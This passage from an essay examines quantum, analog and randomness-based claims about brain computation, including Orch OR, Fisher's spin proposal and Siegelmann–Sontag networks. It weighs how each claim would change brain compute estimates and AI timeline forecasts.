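Both magnetic isotopes are lighter than both non-magnetic ones, so the experiment does not fully separate spin from mass. Mass is still an unlikely explanation, since the dose differed far more between xenon-131 and xenon-132 than between xenon-132 and xenon-134. Repeating the test with xenon-130, which is lighter than xenon-131 and has no spin, would help distinguish the two explanations.

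The result would not confirm Fisher's theory even if spin is the cause, because xenon is not part of his mechanism. Xenon's nuclear spin might instead affect the electrons in a radical pair, as some researchers have also proposed for lithium. Neither explanation requires a long-lived quantum memory. Straub and colleagues call these models speculative because they do not connect the spins to a biological function that would change behaviour.

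### The brain-scan claim

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez of Trinity College Dublin reported possible signs of entanglement in living human brains. They adapted an argument from quantum gravity research that anything that can entangle two quantum systems must itself be non-classical. They used hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water as the quantum systems. They set an MRI scanner to suppress ordinary signals and pick up correlations between spins, and found bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat that depended on whether the person was awake. They suggested that brain functions related to consciousness had entangled the nuclei.

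Critics object that this kind of signal does not require entanglement. Researchers have detected similar signals from plain water since the 1990s, and classical physics can explain them, because magnetised water in one place produces a weak field that acts on water elsewhere. A 3-tesla scanner aligns only about one hydrogen nucleus in 100,000, and a nearly random collection of spins like this can produce the signal with no entangled pairs. Each heartbeat also moves blood and brain tissue, which could change the signal in time with the heartbeat, and breathing and circulation, which differ between waking and sleep, could affect it too. Kerskens and López Pérez found no matching change in ordinary MRI signals, but this does not rule out a classical effect that their unusual settings were more sensitive to. They also measured hydrogen in water rather than phosphorus in clusters, so they did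 not test Fisher's mechanism.

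## What quantum states, exact real numbers or randomness could add to computation

If nuclear spins or microtubules held quantum states long enough to compute with them, the added computing power would depend on how many qubits the brain entangled at once and what it used them for. Even without qubits, the brain might outdo ordinary computers if its synapses had infinitely precise strengths. Some people hope that chaos or randomness could also give it this advantage.

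### The cost of simulating qubits

If the brain used qubits, matching it would take more computing resources but would still be possible, because a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer. The most direct simulation stores all 2^*n* numbers that describe *n* qubits, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, and updates the whole list at every step. Each number takes 16 bytes at full precision, so the simulation needs 2^(*n*+4) bytes of memory (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*). That is 69 gigabytes for 32 qubits and 18 petabytes for 50.

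De Raedt and colleagues simulated 50 qubits on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The 16,384 chips they used had room for only an eighth of the data, so they compressed each number from 16 bytes to 2.

The amount of arithmetic grows just as fast. An operation on a single qubit changes the whole list, which takes about 14 FLOP per number. If the brain contained a 36-qubit computer performing 1,000 operations per second, simulating it this way would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for the whole brain. With 56 qubits it would take 10^21 FLOP/s, and with 100 qubits about 2 × 10^34.

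A simulation can save memory by taking longer. It can work through every sequence of steps that leads to a given result and add up their contributions one at a time, instead of storing the list. This is why PSPACE, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, includes every problem a quantum computer can solve quickly. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) mentions this result in passing.

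Some large groups of qubits take much less computation to simulate than others. *The Quantum Frontier* (2012), a survey of the field, explains that a noise-free quantum algorithm must entangle many qubits to gain an exponential speed-up, but that entanglement is far from sufficient, because ordinary computers can efficiently simulate some highly entangled systems. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had simulated a 104-qubit processor on the JUPITER supercomputer (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer*). Storing 2^104 numbers at full precision would take about 3 × 10^32 bytes, so the simulation must have exploited some special structure in the calculation. Estimating the compute needed to simulate a quantum computer in the brain would therefore require knowing what its qubits do as well as how many there are.

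### Which problems a quantum computer speeds up

Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, describes a 19-second quantum calculation that might have taken a supercomputer a century. Speed-ups on this scale occur only for particular kinds of problem.

The most famous example is factoring, for which Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm in 1994. It relies on a repeating pattern, which can be seen by factoring 15. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find its length this way. A quantum computer puts all the powers into superposition and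 makes the wrong lengths cancel out.

Most problems have no such pattern. If the only way to find an answer is to try possibilities one by one, a quantum algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 can find it in about the square root of the number of possibilities. Searching a million possibilities takes around a thousand steps. Other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do better on this problem.

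A square-root speedup is modest when there is little time to search. A conscious moment in Orch OR lasts 25 milliseconds. At 10^7 steps per second, Hameroff's later switching rate for tubulin, that allows 250,000 steps, enough to search about 6 × 10^10 possibilities. An ordinary computer could match this by checking 2.5 × 10^12 possibilities per second. If each check took fewer than 400 FLOP, this would require less than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. If every neuron ran its own search, the computer would need much more compute, because 10^11 neurons would do the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^23 checks per second.

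Classical algorithms are improving too. The *k*-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a formula made of short clauses. Quantum search takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a new classical algorithm from OpenAI that takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The new algorithm takes fewer steps than quantum search when *n* is large enough. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, *n* must exceed 2^256, which is close to the number of atoms in the visible universe.

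Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, make a similar point about quantum speed-ups. An algorithm that takes 9,000*n*^7 steps is faster than one that takes 2^*n* steps on large inputs, but slower for every input size *n* from 2 to 53. If the problems a brain faces are small, a quantum algorithm whose step count grows more slowly might give it no advantage.

A theorem from 2026 limits where the larger speed-ups can occur. It applies to yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits, with difficulty measured by how many bits the computer has to read. When a quantum computer reads *T* bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits of the string. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial depends noticeably on at least one bit, unless it is nearly constant. An ordinary computer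 could therefore read that bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the answer was almost certain. In November 2026 a startup announced that an AI model had proved the conjecture (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). For most strings, an ordinary computer thus needs to read at most some fixed power of *T* bits, so the quantum speed-up is not exponential.

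The theorem does not apply to factoring or quantum chemistry. Aaronson adds that exponential speed-ups are possible even with random bits if the task is to find something rather than answer yes or no. The theorem also does not directly apply to brains, because sights and sounds are full of patterns. But anyone who proposes a large quantum speed-up in the brain still needs to name the problem it solves and explain why that problem suits a quantum computer.

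People are poor at the tasks where quantum computers are known to excel. Litt and colleagues see no evidence that brains can factor large numbers quickly or do anything comparable. This suggests that brains do not use quantum computation, but does not prove it. People are also slow at long multiplication, although their neurons carry out an enormous number of simple operations every second. A brain could use quantum computation for something unconscious, such as vision. But then some ability of the brain should be beyond any classical algorithm with realistic resources, and advocates of quantum cognition have not identified one.

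The brain is made of molecules, and the compute needed to simulate molecules exactly grows exponentially with the number of atoms. A participant in the online discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* offers this as the best case for needing a quantum computer, but expects approximations to be enough. That expectation is reasonable, because only the molecules' effects on signals matter, such as how quickly an ion channel opens, and researchers can measure these effects without solving the quantum equations.

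### Entanglement in small clusters

A brain could contain a vast number of qubits and still take fairly little compute to simulate. Suppose qubits are entangled only within clusters of *k*, and the clusters influence one another only through ordinary signals such as calcium. A simulation can then treat each cluster separately. For each cluster, it stores 2^*k* numbers and performs about 2^*k* operations per step, ignoring a factor of about 14 for the arithmetic on each number. Doubling the number of clusters doubles the total compute, and so does adding one qubit to every cluster.

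As an extreme case, imagine that each of the 10^15 operations per second in Carlsmith's central estimate is really one step of such a cluster:

| Qubits per cluster | Operations per step | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 8 | 256 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 1 million | 10^21 |
| 50 | 10^15 | 10^30 |

Clusters of eight would raise the estimate 256-fold, which is less than the spread between published estimates. Clusters of 20 would raise it to the level that Carlsmith considers less than 10% likely to be necessary, and clusters of 50 would raise it beyond the capacity of any existing hardware.

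Jozsa and Linden proved a general version of this in *On the role of entanglement in quantum computational speed-up*. If a noise-free quantum computation never entangles more than a fixed number of qubits in one block, an ordinary computer can simulate it efficiently, even if the qubits regroup into different blocks as it runs. So small quantum processors linked only by classical signals cannot achieve an exponential speed-up, however many there are.

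According to *The classical-quantum boundary for correlations* (2011), the theorem is less clear-cut for noisy states, because qubits in different blocks can be correlated without being entangled, and such correlations might still be useful. The example above avoids this difficulty. If the clusters exchange only classical signals, the simulation can pick the outcome of each random event as it happens, pass it on and keep a separate list for every cluster.

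Whether Fisher's proposal fits the example depends on how far entanglement spreads. A Posner molecule has six phosphorus spins and a bound pair has twelve, so simulating a molecule on its own would take 64 operations per step, and a pair 4,096. But the proposal requires entanglement between phosphates in different molecules. Each of a molecule's six phosphates could have a partner in another molecule, whose other phosphates have partners of their own, so the entangled group could keep growing. Its size would depend on how quickly new links form and how soon decoherence breaks the old ones. If the links last less than a second, as the less favourable estimates suggest, large groups are much harder to build.

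### Neural networks with exact weights

Mathematicians have found another route past the Turing machine, and it involves no quantum mechanics. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied a network of simple model neurons. Neuron *i* has an output *x*_i between 0 and 1, which it updates at every step:

*x*_i(*t* + 1) = σ( Σ_j *a*_ij *x*_j(*t*) + Σ_j *b*_ij *u*_j(*t*) + *c*_i )

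The *u*_j are external inputs, and the weights *a*_ij and *b*_ij set how strongly each signal counts. The function σ turns negative totals into 0 and totals above 1 into 1, and leaves other totals unchanged.

*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) describes how the weights of such a network determine what it can compute. With whole-number weights, the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. With fractions as weights, it can compute anything a Turing machine can. With arbitrary real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits and no pattern, it can compute more than a Turing machine can.

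The extra power comes from storing an infinite table in one number. For example, the *n*th digit of a weight could be 1 if program number *n* eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The network could then solve the halting problem by multiplying the number repeatedly to bring the required digit to the front and reading it. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction uses about 1,000 neurons and a weight that encodes a separate circuit for every possible length of input. Given exponentially many steps, networks of this kind can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of bits, including the non-computable ones.

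The network does not compute these answers, so the weight has to contain them from the start. A brain could not get such a weight from its genes, which contain a finite amount of information, or from any learning procedure that follows an algorithm.

The network also needs very precise weights. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the number of binary digits that matter grows in proportion to the running time. At one digit per step, a network that runs for 1,000 steps needs weights correct to about one part in 10^301. Siegelmann and Sontag accept that a network with ordinary fractions as weights would behave the same way over any finite period.

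They nevertheless suggest that their model could answer Penrose's challenge within conventional computer science, since it exceeds Turing machines without new physics. They concede that the model may be irrelevant to the brain, because neurons are often thought to have low precision. But they also suggest that the limit on precision might lie in what an observer can measure, and that the neuron's internal values might still be exact.

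Noise inside the network undermines this suggestion. Siegelmann and Sontag call their networks mildly robust because, for any running time, a small enough error does no harm. But the tolerable error shrinks as the running time increases, whereas noise in a real neuron stays roughly constant. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even slight noise in the network's internal values at every step reduces the network to a finite automaton, provided the noise varies smoothly enough and the network must give the right answer with a fixed probability above one half. This holds even if the weights are exact real numbers and the running time is unlimited. Their theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, which are closer to real neurons.

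Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that some common kinds of noise prevent the network from performing many tasks that a finite automaton can perform. For example, the network could not reliably remember the first symbol of an arbitrarily long message, because the noise has some chance of wiping out the memory at every step.

These theorems rule out the possibility that the brain gains non-computable abilities from the exact values of its synapses. They do not imply that the brain is a weak computer. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is fixed, but it has an enormous number of states.

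### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two nearly identical brains doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would grow by a factor of about 10^30 in one second. Predicting what a particular brain will do a second later would then require measuring its state with 100 extra binary digits of precision. That measurement is practically impossible, but the added computation is not an obstacle, because a computer can easily do arithmetic with 100 more digits.

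A brain compute estimate does not require this kind of prediction. A weather model can produce realistic storms without reproducing the storm that hits a given town next month. Similarly, a simulated brain could be as good at chess or medicine as the original while making different moves and having different thoughts. The original would not repeat itself exactly either, because its neurons are noisy. An ability that depended on one exact sequence of events would fail the next time the person tried to use it.

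Being hard to simulate also does not make something a powerful computer. *Computing over the Reals* points out that to compute with a physical system, someone would have to translate a problem into a starting state, let the system run, and translate its final state into an answer. A chaotic system is a bad choice for this, because the slightest error in preparing the starting state leads to a different answer.

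### Randomness, and what Aaronson leaves open

Many processes in the brain involve chance. For instance, when a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse may or may not release its signalling chemical. A computer can imitate this with a random number generator. If each of 10^15 synaptic events per second needed one random number, and generating each number took ten FLOP, the total would be 10^16 FLOP/s, still within Carlsmith's range.

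Most computers use pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule produces from a short starting value. Participants in the online discussion disagree about whether pseudorandom numbers are good enough in theory, since a proof that no efficient test can tell them from true randomness would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about hard problems. In practice, a computer can use a physical source instead. Current running backwards through a diode produces quantum noise without needing a long-lived superposition. One participant adds that nobody has described a thought process that needs quantum randomness rather than ordinary thermal noise.

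An endless series of fair coin tosses is, with probability one, non-computable, meaning that no algorithm would produce exactly that series. But the tosses do not help anyone solve a non-computable problem, so they do not give Penrose what he wants. If a machine that tosses coins gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary machine can work through every possible series of tosses and choose the more common answer. Randomness also adds nothing to computations with very little memory, according to a proof that Fortnow lists among OpenAI's results of October 2026. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) mentions a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

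A coin whose probability of heads was a non-computable number would be an exception. A machine could learn the digits of that number by tossing the coin repeatedly and counting heads, and the digits could encode answers that no algorithm can find. But learning *m* binary digits takes about 4^*m* tosses. A brain that made 10^15 tosses per second for a century would learn about 40 digits, which an ordinary computer could store.

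In his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson distinguishes whether brains are computable from whether they are predictable. He thinks a Turing machine with access to random numbers can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision, and so presumably the brain. He leaves open whether anyone could copy a particular brain or predict what it will do. People can copy a program, restart it and move it to another machine, but nobody knows how to do this with a brain. If the details that matter are quantum states, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying them exactly. Quantum teleportation could move them, but only by destroying the original.

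Aaronson imagines a scientist who hands you a sealed envelope containing the paper you are about to write. If quantum chance affects your choices, the scientist could at best offer a program that produces papers with the same probabilities as you do. Even that might be impossible if the program needed details of your brain that nobody could measure without killing you. He thinks such a limit might matter for free will and personal identity. It would also matter for uploading a particular person to a computer. But it would not affect a brain compute estimate, because a program that wrote papers as good as yours would be enough, even if it never wrote the same ones.

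### Whether a finite brain holds finite information

A more general argument against non-computable thought is that the brain can hold only a finite amount of information, and one reason given is noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) shows that the memory of a system with random noise grows as the logarithm of its precision. A quantity with noise of about a thousandth of its range can store roughly 10 bits, and making it a thousand times more precise adds only 10 more. If the brain stored 10 bits in each of 10^15 synapses, it would hold 10^16 bits.

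*Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) generalises this into the hypothesis that a system with limited memory shows no non-computable behaviour, even if it runs forever. It defines memory as the most information the system can carry from one moment to the next. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports proofs of the hypothesis for several kinds of system and noise. It also reports that the long-run statistics of some systems are non-computable without noise but become computable with a little noise.

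Another version relies on fundamental physics and would apply even to a brain without noise. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, counting all its mass as energy, this is about 2 × 10^42 bits. The bound is useless as an estimate of what the brain actually stores, since it is 10^26 times the synaptic figure above. But it is finite, so the brain could not contain even one number with infinitely many independent digits. That would exclude Siegelmann and Sontag's exact weights without any appeal to noise.

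Penrose's views give him grounds to reject the premises. Bekenstein derived his bound by considering what happens when objects fall into black holes, and assumed that standard quantum theory still applies there. Penrose thinks that quantum theory has to change where gravity matters. Aaronson recalls that Penrose corrected him for saying "quantum gravity", because the phrase implies that only general relativity needs changing, and preferred "gravitized quantum mechanics".

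He could also accept the bound on the number of states but deny that it settles the matter, because it does not determine which state comes next. If no algorithm can reproduce the outcomes of collapse, an endless series of them is non-computable even if each collapse has only two possible outcomes. The argument from noise has the same gap, because it assumes that the noise is truly random. In Orch OR, some of what looks like noise would be the non-computable choice itself.

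Maudlin pointed out that some program could still reproduce everything a person does in a finite life. Penrose replied that a table of responses would be far too large, and Bekenstein's bound does not weaken that reply. A brain with 2 × 10^42 bits could be in any of 2^(2 × 10^42) states, and a table with one row for each would not fit in the visible universe.

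## Why most neuroscientists reject quantum accounts of cognition

Most neuroscientists think the brain's abilities come from networks of neurons that exchange electrical and chemical signals, without quantum computation. There appears to be no direct survey of their views, so the evidence for this is indirect. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that few researchers find quantum processing in microtubules plausible. Lifeboat Foundation's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* says that most scientists are sceptical because there is little evidence. The field's daily work also suggests this, since neuroscientists mostly record spikes, trace connections and model networks, while the best-known quantum proposals come from physicists and an anaesthesiologist. Many neuroscientists have probably never examined these proposals in detail, so their lack of interest is weaker evidence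 against them than the arguments of critics who have.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp stated the majority view in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (*Nature*, 2006). They saw little reason to use quantum mechanics to explain higher brain functions. They said two discoveries would make them take the idea more seriously, though they would still consider it very unlikely: controllable, slowly decohering qubits in neurons connected by synapses, and an efficient quantum algorithm for something the brain computes. Fisher's nuclear spins might decohere slowly enough, but his proposal includes neither a way to control them nor an algorithm.

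### What ordinary neuroscience explains

Neuroscientists can often predict the effects of changes to the brain. Damage to part of the primary visual cortex leaves a blind area in the matching part of the visual field. Electrical stimulation of a spot in the motor cortex moves a particular part of the body. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which help strengthen synapses, impair some kinds of learning. Cochlear implants send electrical pulses to the auditory nerve, which lets many deaf people understand speech.

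Brain damage destroys microtubules along with synapses, so its effects can't show which of them did the computing. Stimulation and receptor-blocking drugs provide better evidence because they act mainly on the neuron's membrane. They show that changing electrical and chemical signals is enough to change perception, movement and learning. But a quantum process inside the cell could still help determine when the neuron fires.

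Litt and colleagues argue that quantum events in the brain are too brief to matter. They cite evidence that recording spike times to within a millisecond captures nearly all the information in a series of spikes, because synapses are unreliable and spike timing varies slightly. Even the barn owl's exceptionally fast hearing is precise only to about a microsecond. But the timescales alone don't support their conclusion, since a fast process can have slow effects. A computer's transistors switch in less than a nanosecond but determine what is on the screen a second later. The millisecond figure does mean that a useful quantum computation should eventually change spikes or synapses by amounts neuroscientists can measure.

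Some advocates say that conventional neuroscience cannot explain how millions of neurons synchronise, and propose entanglement instead. Kukushkin, in *Quantum Entanglement / Consciousness*, replies that neurons synchronise by exciting and inhibiting one another, a process researchers understand as well as anything in the brain. For example, a group of inhibitory neurons can silence many others at once. The inhibition wears off in all of them at about the same time, so they fire together. This cycle can repeat about 40 times a second, the rhythm that Orch OR associates with conscious moments.

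### Why microtubules and why brains

Microtubules are in nearly every plant and animal cell. Litt and colleagues ask why only those in the brain would perform quantum computation, and whether carrots would be conscious if their microtubules did too.

The objection that microtubules are not unique to neurons is less decisive than it sounds. Plants and bacteria also have ion channels, but those in neurons support thought because of how they are arranged and connected. Litt and colleagues call the distribution of microtubules in neurons unexceptional, which overlooks the unusual arrangement in dendrites that Hameroff emphasises. A bigger problem is that his theory does not explain how differences in microtubules would make one species more capable than another.

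Conventional neuroscience can at least propose explanations for why brains differ in ability. Litt and colleagues give the example of spindle neurons, large cells that seem to be active when people control themselves or notice their own errors. They believed that only humans and great apes had these cells, and that species with more of them did better at such tasks. Biologists have since found spindle neurons in whales, elephants and macaques, so the example is weaker than it was in 2006. But it still connects a measurable difference between brains to a difference in ability, which the microtubule theory has yet to do.

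In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that colchicine, a gout drug that breaks up microtubules, does not make patients unconscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that their arguments were highly misleading and partly wrong on the facts. The colchicine argument is weak, because little of the drug reaches the brain and the microtubules of mature neurons are unusually stable. Colchicine does impair learning when researchers inject it directly into rats' brains, but it also blocks transport inside neurons and kills some of them, so this result doesn't support Orch OR either.

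Churchland (1996), in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, considers the theory's lack of explanations worse than its lack of data. She asks how quantum coherence in microtubules would help explain memories, hallucinations, the effects of attention or how people fill in their blind spot. In her view, "pixie dust in the synapses" would explain about as much. Hameroff proposes that an enzyme writes bits onto tubulin. This suggests where memories might be stored, but it does not explain how someone recalls one event rather than another.

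Litt and colleagues also doubt that evolution would have produced a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking the majority value. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and checking a qubit directly can destroy its superposition. Engineers instead spread the state over several entangled qubits and make joint measurements that reveal errors without revealing the state. Litt and colleagues find it implausible that such a scheme evolved in a warm brain, especially as nobody has identified a survival benefit that would require it. Evolution has produced many mechanisms that engineers would not have predicted, so this argument can't rule out a quantum brain, but advocates still need to explain how neurons would correct the errors.

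### Quantum effects without quantum computation

Critics of quantum cognition accept that brain chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. In their review of quantum biology, Gassab and colleagues ask whether a particular quantum effect is needed to explain what an organism does, or only describes in more detail what classical models already explain.

To detect quantum tunnelling in enzymes, chemists replace a hydrogen atom with deuterium, which is about twice as heavy, and measure how much the reaction slows at different temperatures. In some enzymes, the results fit a hydrogen atom that sometimes tunnels through the energy barrier, but not one that always goes over it. A model of the cell could use the measured reaction rate without simulating the tunnelling.

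Bird navigation is a less certain case. According to the leading hypothesis, light creates a radical pair, and the bird's orientation in the Earth's magnetic field changes the amount of a chemical that the pair's reaction produces. Researchers have not established which molecules are involved or how the reaction affects neurons. Even if the hypothesis is right, the quantum effect works as a sensor, and the brain could process its output classically. Similarly, a light-sensitive cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, but this doesn't make vision a quantum computation.

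Ion channels are more directly involved in thought because they generate spikes. Some researchers have proposed that ions pass through the narrowest part of a channel in a coherent quantum state. But Gassab and colleagues note that classical models reproduce many of the measurements and that few observations clearly require coherence.

Litt and colleagues compare the brain to an ordinary computer chip. Engineers need quantum mechanics to understand how electrons move through a transistor, but they design the transistor so that individual quantum events don't affect its output, which lets programmers ignore them. Litt and colleagues think quantum fluctuations are similarly noise in neurons. A particular fluctuation might determine whether an ion channel opens and a neuron fires at a given moment, but the brain's abilities don't depend on it.

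Psychologists have added to the confusion by using the name "quantum cognition" for a field that does not assume any microscopic quantum processes in the brain (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Bayes or Heisenberg*). The field borrows the mathematics of quantum theory to model judgement. For instance, people often answer two survey questions differently when the order is reversed, and quantum theory already has equations for measurements whose order matters. These models have made successful predictions, sometimes with fewer adjustable numbers than classical models. But answering the first question changes what a person has in mind when the second one comes, and ordinary neurons can produce that effect.

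### A quantum trigger at the synapse

In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a quantum event determines whether a synapse releases its signalling chemical when a spike arrives. This would give quantum mechanics a larger role than it has in ordinary chemistry, but a smaller one than it has in quantum computation.

In Beck and Eccles's model, a particle triggers neurotransmitter release by tunnelling through an energy barrier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness*, quantum effects outweigh thermal ones over a few nanometres at room temperature only if the particle's effective mass is below about ten electron masses. Even a hydrogen nucleus, at 1,836 electron masses, is far too heavy, so Beck and Eccles suggested that an electron moves between molecules. This takes at most about 10^-12 seconds,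 a thousandth of the time the fastest cellular processes take. The superposition therefore only has to survive briefly, which makes decoherence much less of a problem than it is for Orch OR.

The model gives probabilities of neurotransmitter release between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with observations. This is weak support, because many models would fit such a wide range. Random thermal motion could also explain why release is a matter of chance.

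Eccles wanted the quantum event to let the mind act on the brain. He and Beck proposed that an intention briefly raises the probability of neurotransmitter release, but they did not explain how. Hepp objected in 1999 that independent random events at separate synapses would only make the network noisy, whereas thought involves many neurons acting together. Beck later suggested that noise might help weak signals cross a threshold, but the encyclopedia describes the problem as unsolved. It adds that Fisher's proposal could address the problem, since entanglement would link events at different synapses.

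Without Eccles's claim that intentions change the probability of neurotransmitter release, Beck and Eccles's model adds only randomness, which hardly affects a brain compute estimate. If intentions did change that probability, release rates would differ from those that chemistry predicts. Beck and Eccles gave no evidence of such a difference.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of quantum accounts fairly point out that neuroscience has not explained consciousness, but this gap is not evidence for their theory. Churchland agreed in 1996 that the field lacked even a conceptual framework for explaining how experience arises from brain activity. She added that it also could not fully explain how someone remembers the punch line of a joke or how typing becomes automatic. Few people would conclude from this that typing needs quantum mechanics. Researchers have learned a great deal since 1996,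 but the problem of experience remains. This leaves room for new ideas, and Churchland praised Penrose and Hameroff for their boldness.

Chalmers, who also thinks consciousness is a deep problem, argues that quantum processes explain experience no better than classical ones do. It is just as hard to explain why collapsing superpositions would produce the taste of coffee as why firing neurons would.

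Defenders can also say that evidence is scarce partly because nobody can yet observe a quantum state inside a working neuron. Churchland complained that researchers tested microtubules in a dish, and that supporters could dismiss a negative result because microtubules might behave differently in a living animal. The same limitation makes the theory hard to rule out. Few neuroscientists are looking for quantum effects, so their failure to find any is weaker evidence against them than it would be after a large search. Theoretical studies have also shown that interacting spins can stay entangled in hot, noisy surroundings if something continually renews the entanglement. Heat alone therefore doesn't rule out entanglement in the brain, but these studies don't identify anything in a neuron that would renew it.

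The lack of tools is a good reason to keep an open mind, but it does not make the theories more likely. Advocates also don't need new tools to name a task that requires quantum computation.

### Consciousness and ability

A theory of consciousness affects brain compute estimates only if consciousness adds to what the brain can do. Koch's recent views show that whether a system is conscious and what it can do are separate questions. He still doubts that a warm, wet brain can support delicate quantum effects, although he is working with Google's quantum computing group on possible links between quantum mechanics and consciousness. In *Famous Brain Scientist Loses His Mind*, the science writer John Horgan reports that Koch says digital computers will never be conscious but treats quantum computers as a different matter. That claim is only about experience, so it doesn't affect a compute estimate.

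Claims about ability are easier to test. In *Our Brains Use Quantum Computation*, a Neuroscience News article about the Dublin brain scans, a researcher suggests that quantum processes could explain why people still outperform supercomputers at making decisions, learning new things and handling unforeseen circumstances. But computers may also have fallen short because nobody had written the right software. AI systems running on ordinary chips have since closed much of the gap, which would be surprising if the human advantage had come from quantum computation.

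## What each claim would do to brain compute estimates and AI forecasts

People who estimate the brain's computing power have mostly set the quantum claims aside without working out what they would change. Carlsmith's endnote on them mentions Fisher, Penrose and Hameroff and refers readers to Tegmark and to Litt and colleagues. Another endnote lists mechanisms he does not discuss, including quantum effects and classical activity in microtubules. Leaving these out was reasonable for a survey of what experts in 2020 thought likely. But it means that all his probabilities assume a non-quantum computer can do what the brain does, and none includes the chance that Penrose is right.

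His most detailed probabilities are for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. He gives a 15% chance that such a model needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30% for 10^13 to 10^15, 30% for 10^15 to 10^17, 20% for 10^17 to 10^21, and 5% for more than 10^21. The last 5% is partly there in case the experts, and perhaps their whole approach, are wrong. It also covers the possibility that the brain uses analogue physics, very fine timing or complex biochemistry to do easily what would take an enormous amount of arithmetic to reproduce. Hameroff's count of tubulin switches would fall in this range, but non-computable thought would not, because no number of FLOP/s could reproduce it.

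Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gives a separate estimate for each level of detail, up to 10^43 FLOP/s, but no figure for a brain whose quantum states matter. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered three levels most plausible, at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Hameroff's 10^26 operations per second is ten times the highest of these, so it is closer to these emulation estimates than to Carlsmith's 10^15.

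### How each claim changes the figure

Carlsmith is looking for a number of FLOP/s large enough for any task the brain can perform, so the most demanding task determines the number.

If the brain has far more classical computing elements than neurons and synapses, and all of them matter, the figure rises from about 10^15 to perhaps 10^26. In Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, an older interview, Hameroff says that this alone pushes AI's goalpost "way, way downstream into the future". The roadmap gives an idea of how far. It estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level, using one price trend for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers. The last row extends both trends to Hameroff's count, at one FLOP per switch:

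| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Hameroff's tubulin switches | 10^26 | about 2093 | about 2048 |

Going from 10^15 to 10^26 takes about 70 years on the slower trend and 40 on the faster one. The faster trend was too optimistic. In 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, so a million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the roadmap had projected for 2019.

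Training an AI system would also become more expensive. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his figures to forecast when people could afford to train human-level systems. Training a model means running it a huge number of times. One image classifier Carlsmith mentions needs 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. If a model takes 10^11 times as much computation to run, training it on the same data also takes about 10^11 times as much.

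Quantum computation would have a less uniform effect. If a single ability depended on a large quantum computation, the compute estimate for the whole brain might be enormous, even though every other task needed no more compute than before. FLOP/s would be the wrong unit for that ability. A forecaster would need to know how many qubits and steps the ability requires, and would have to predict progress in quantum computers instead of ordinary chips. Forecasts for other tasks could stay the same.

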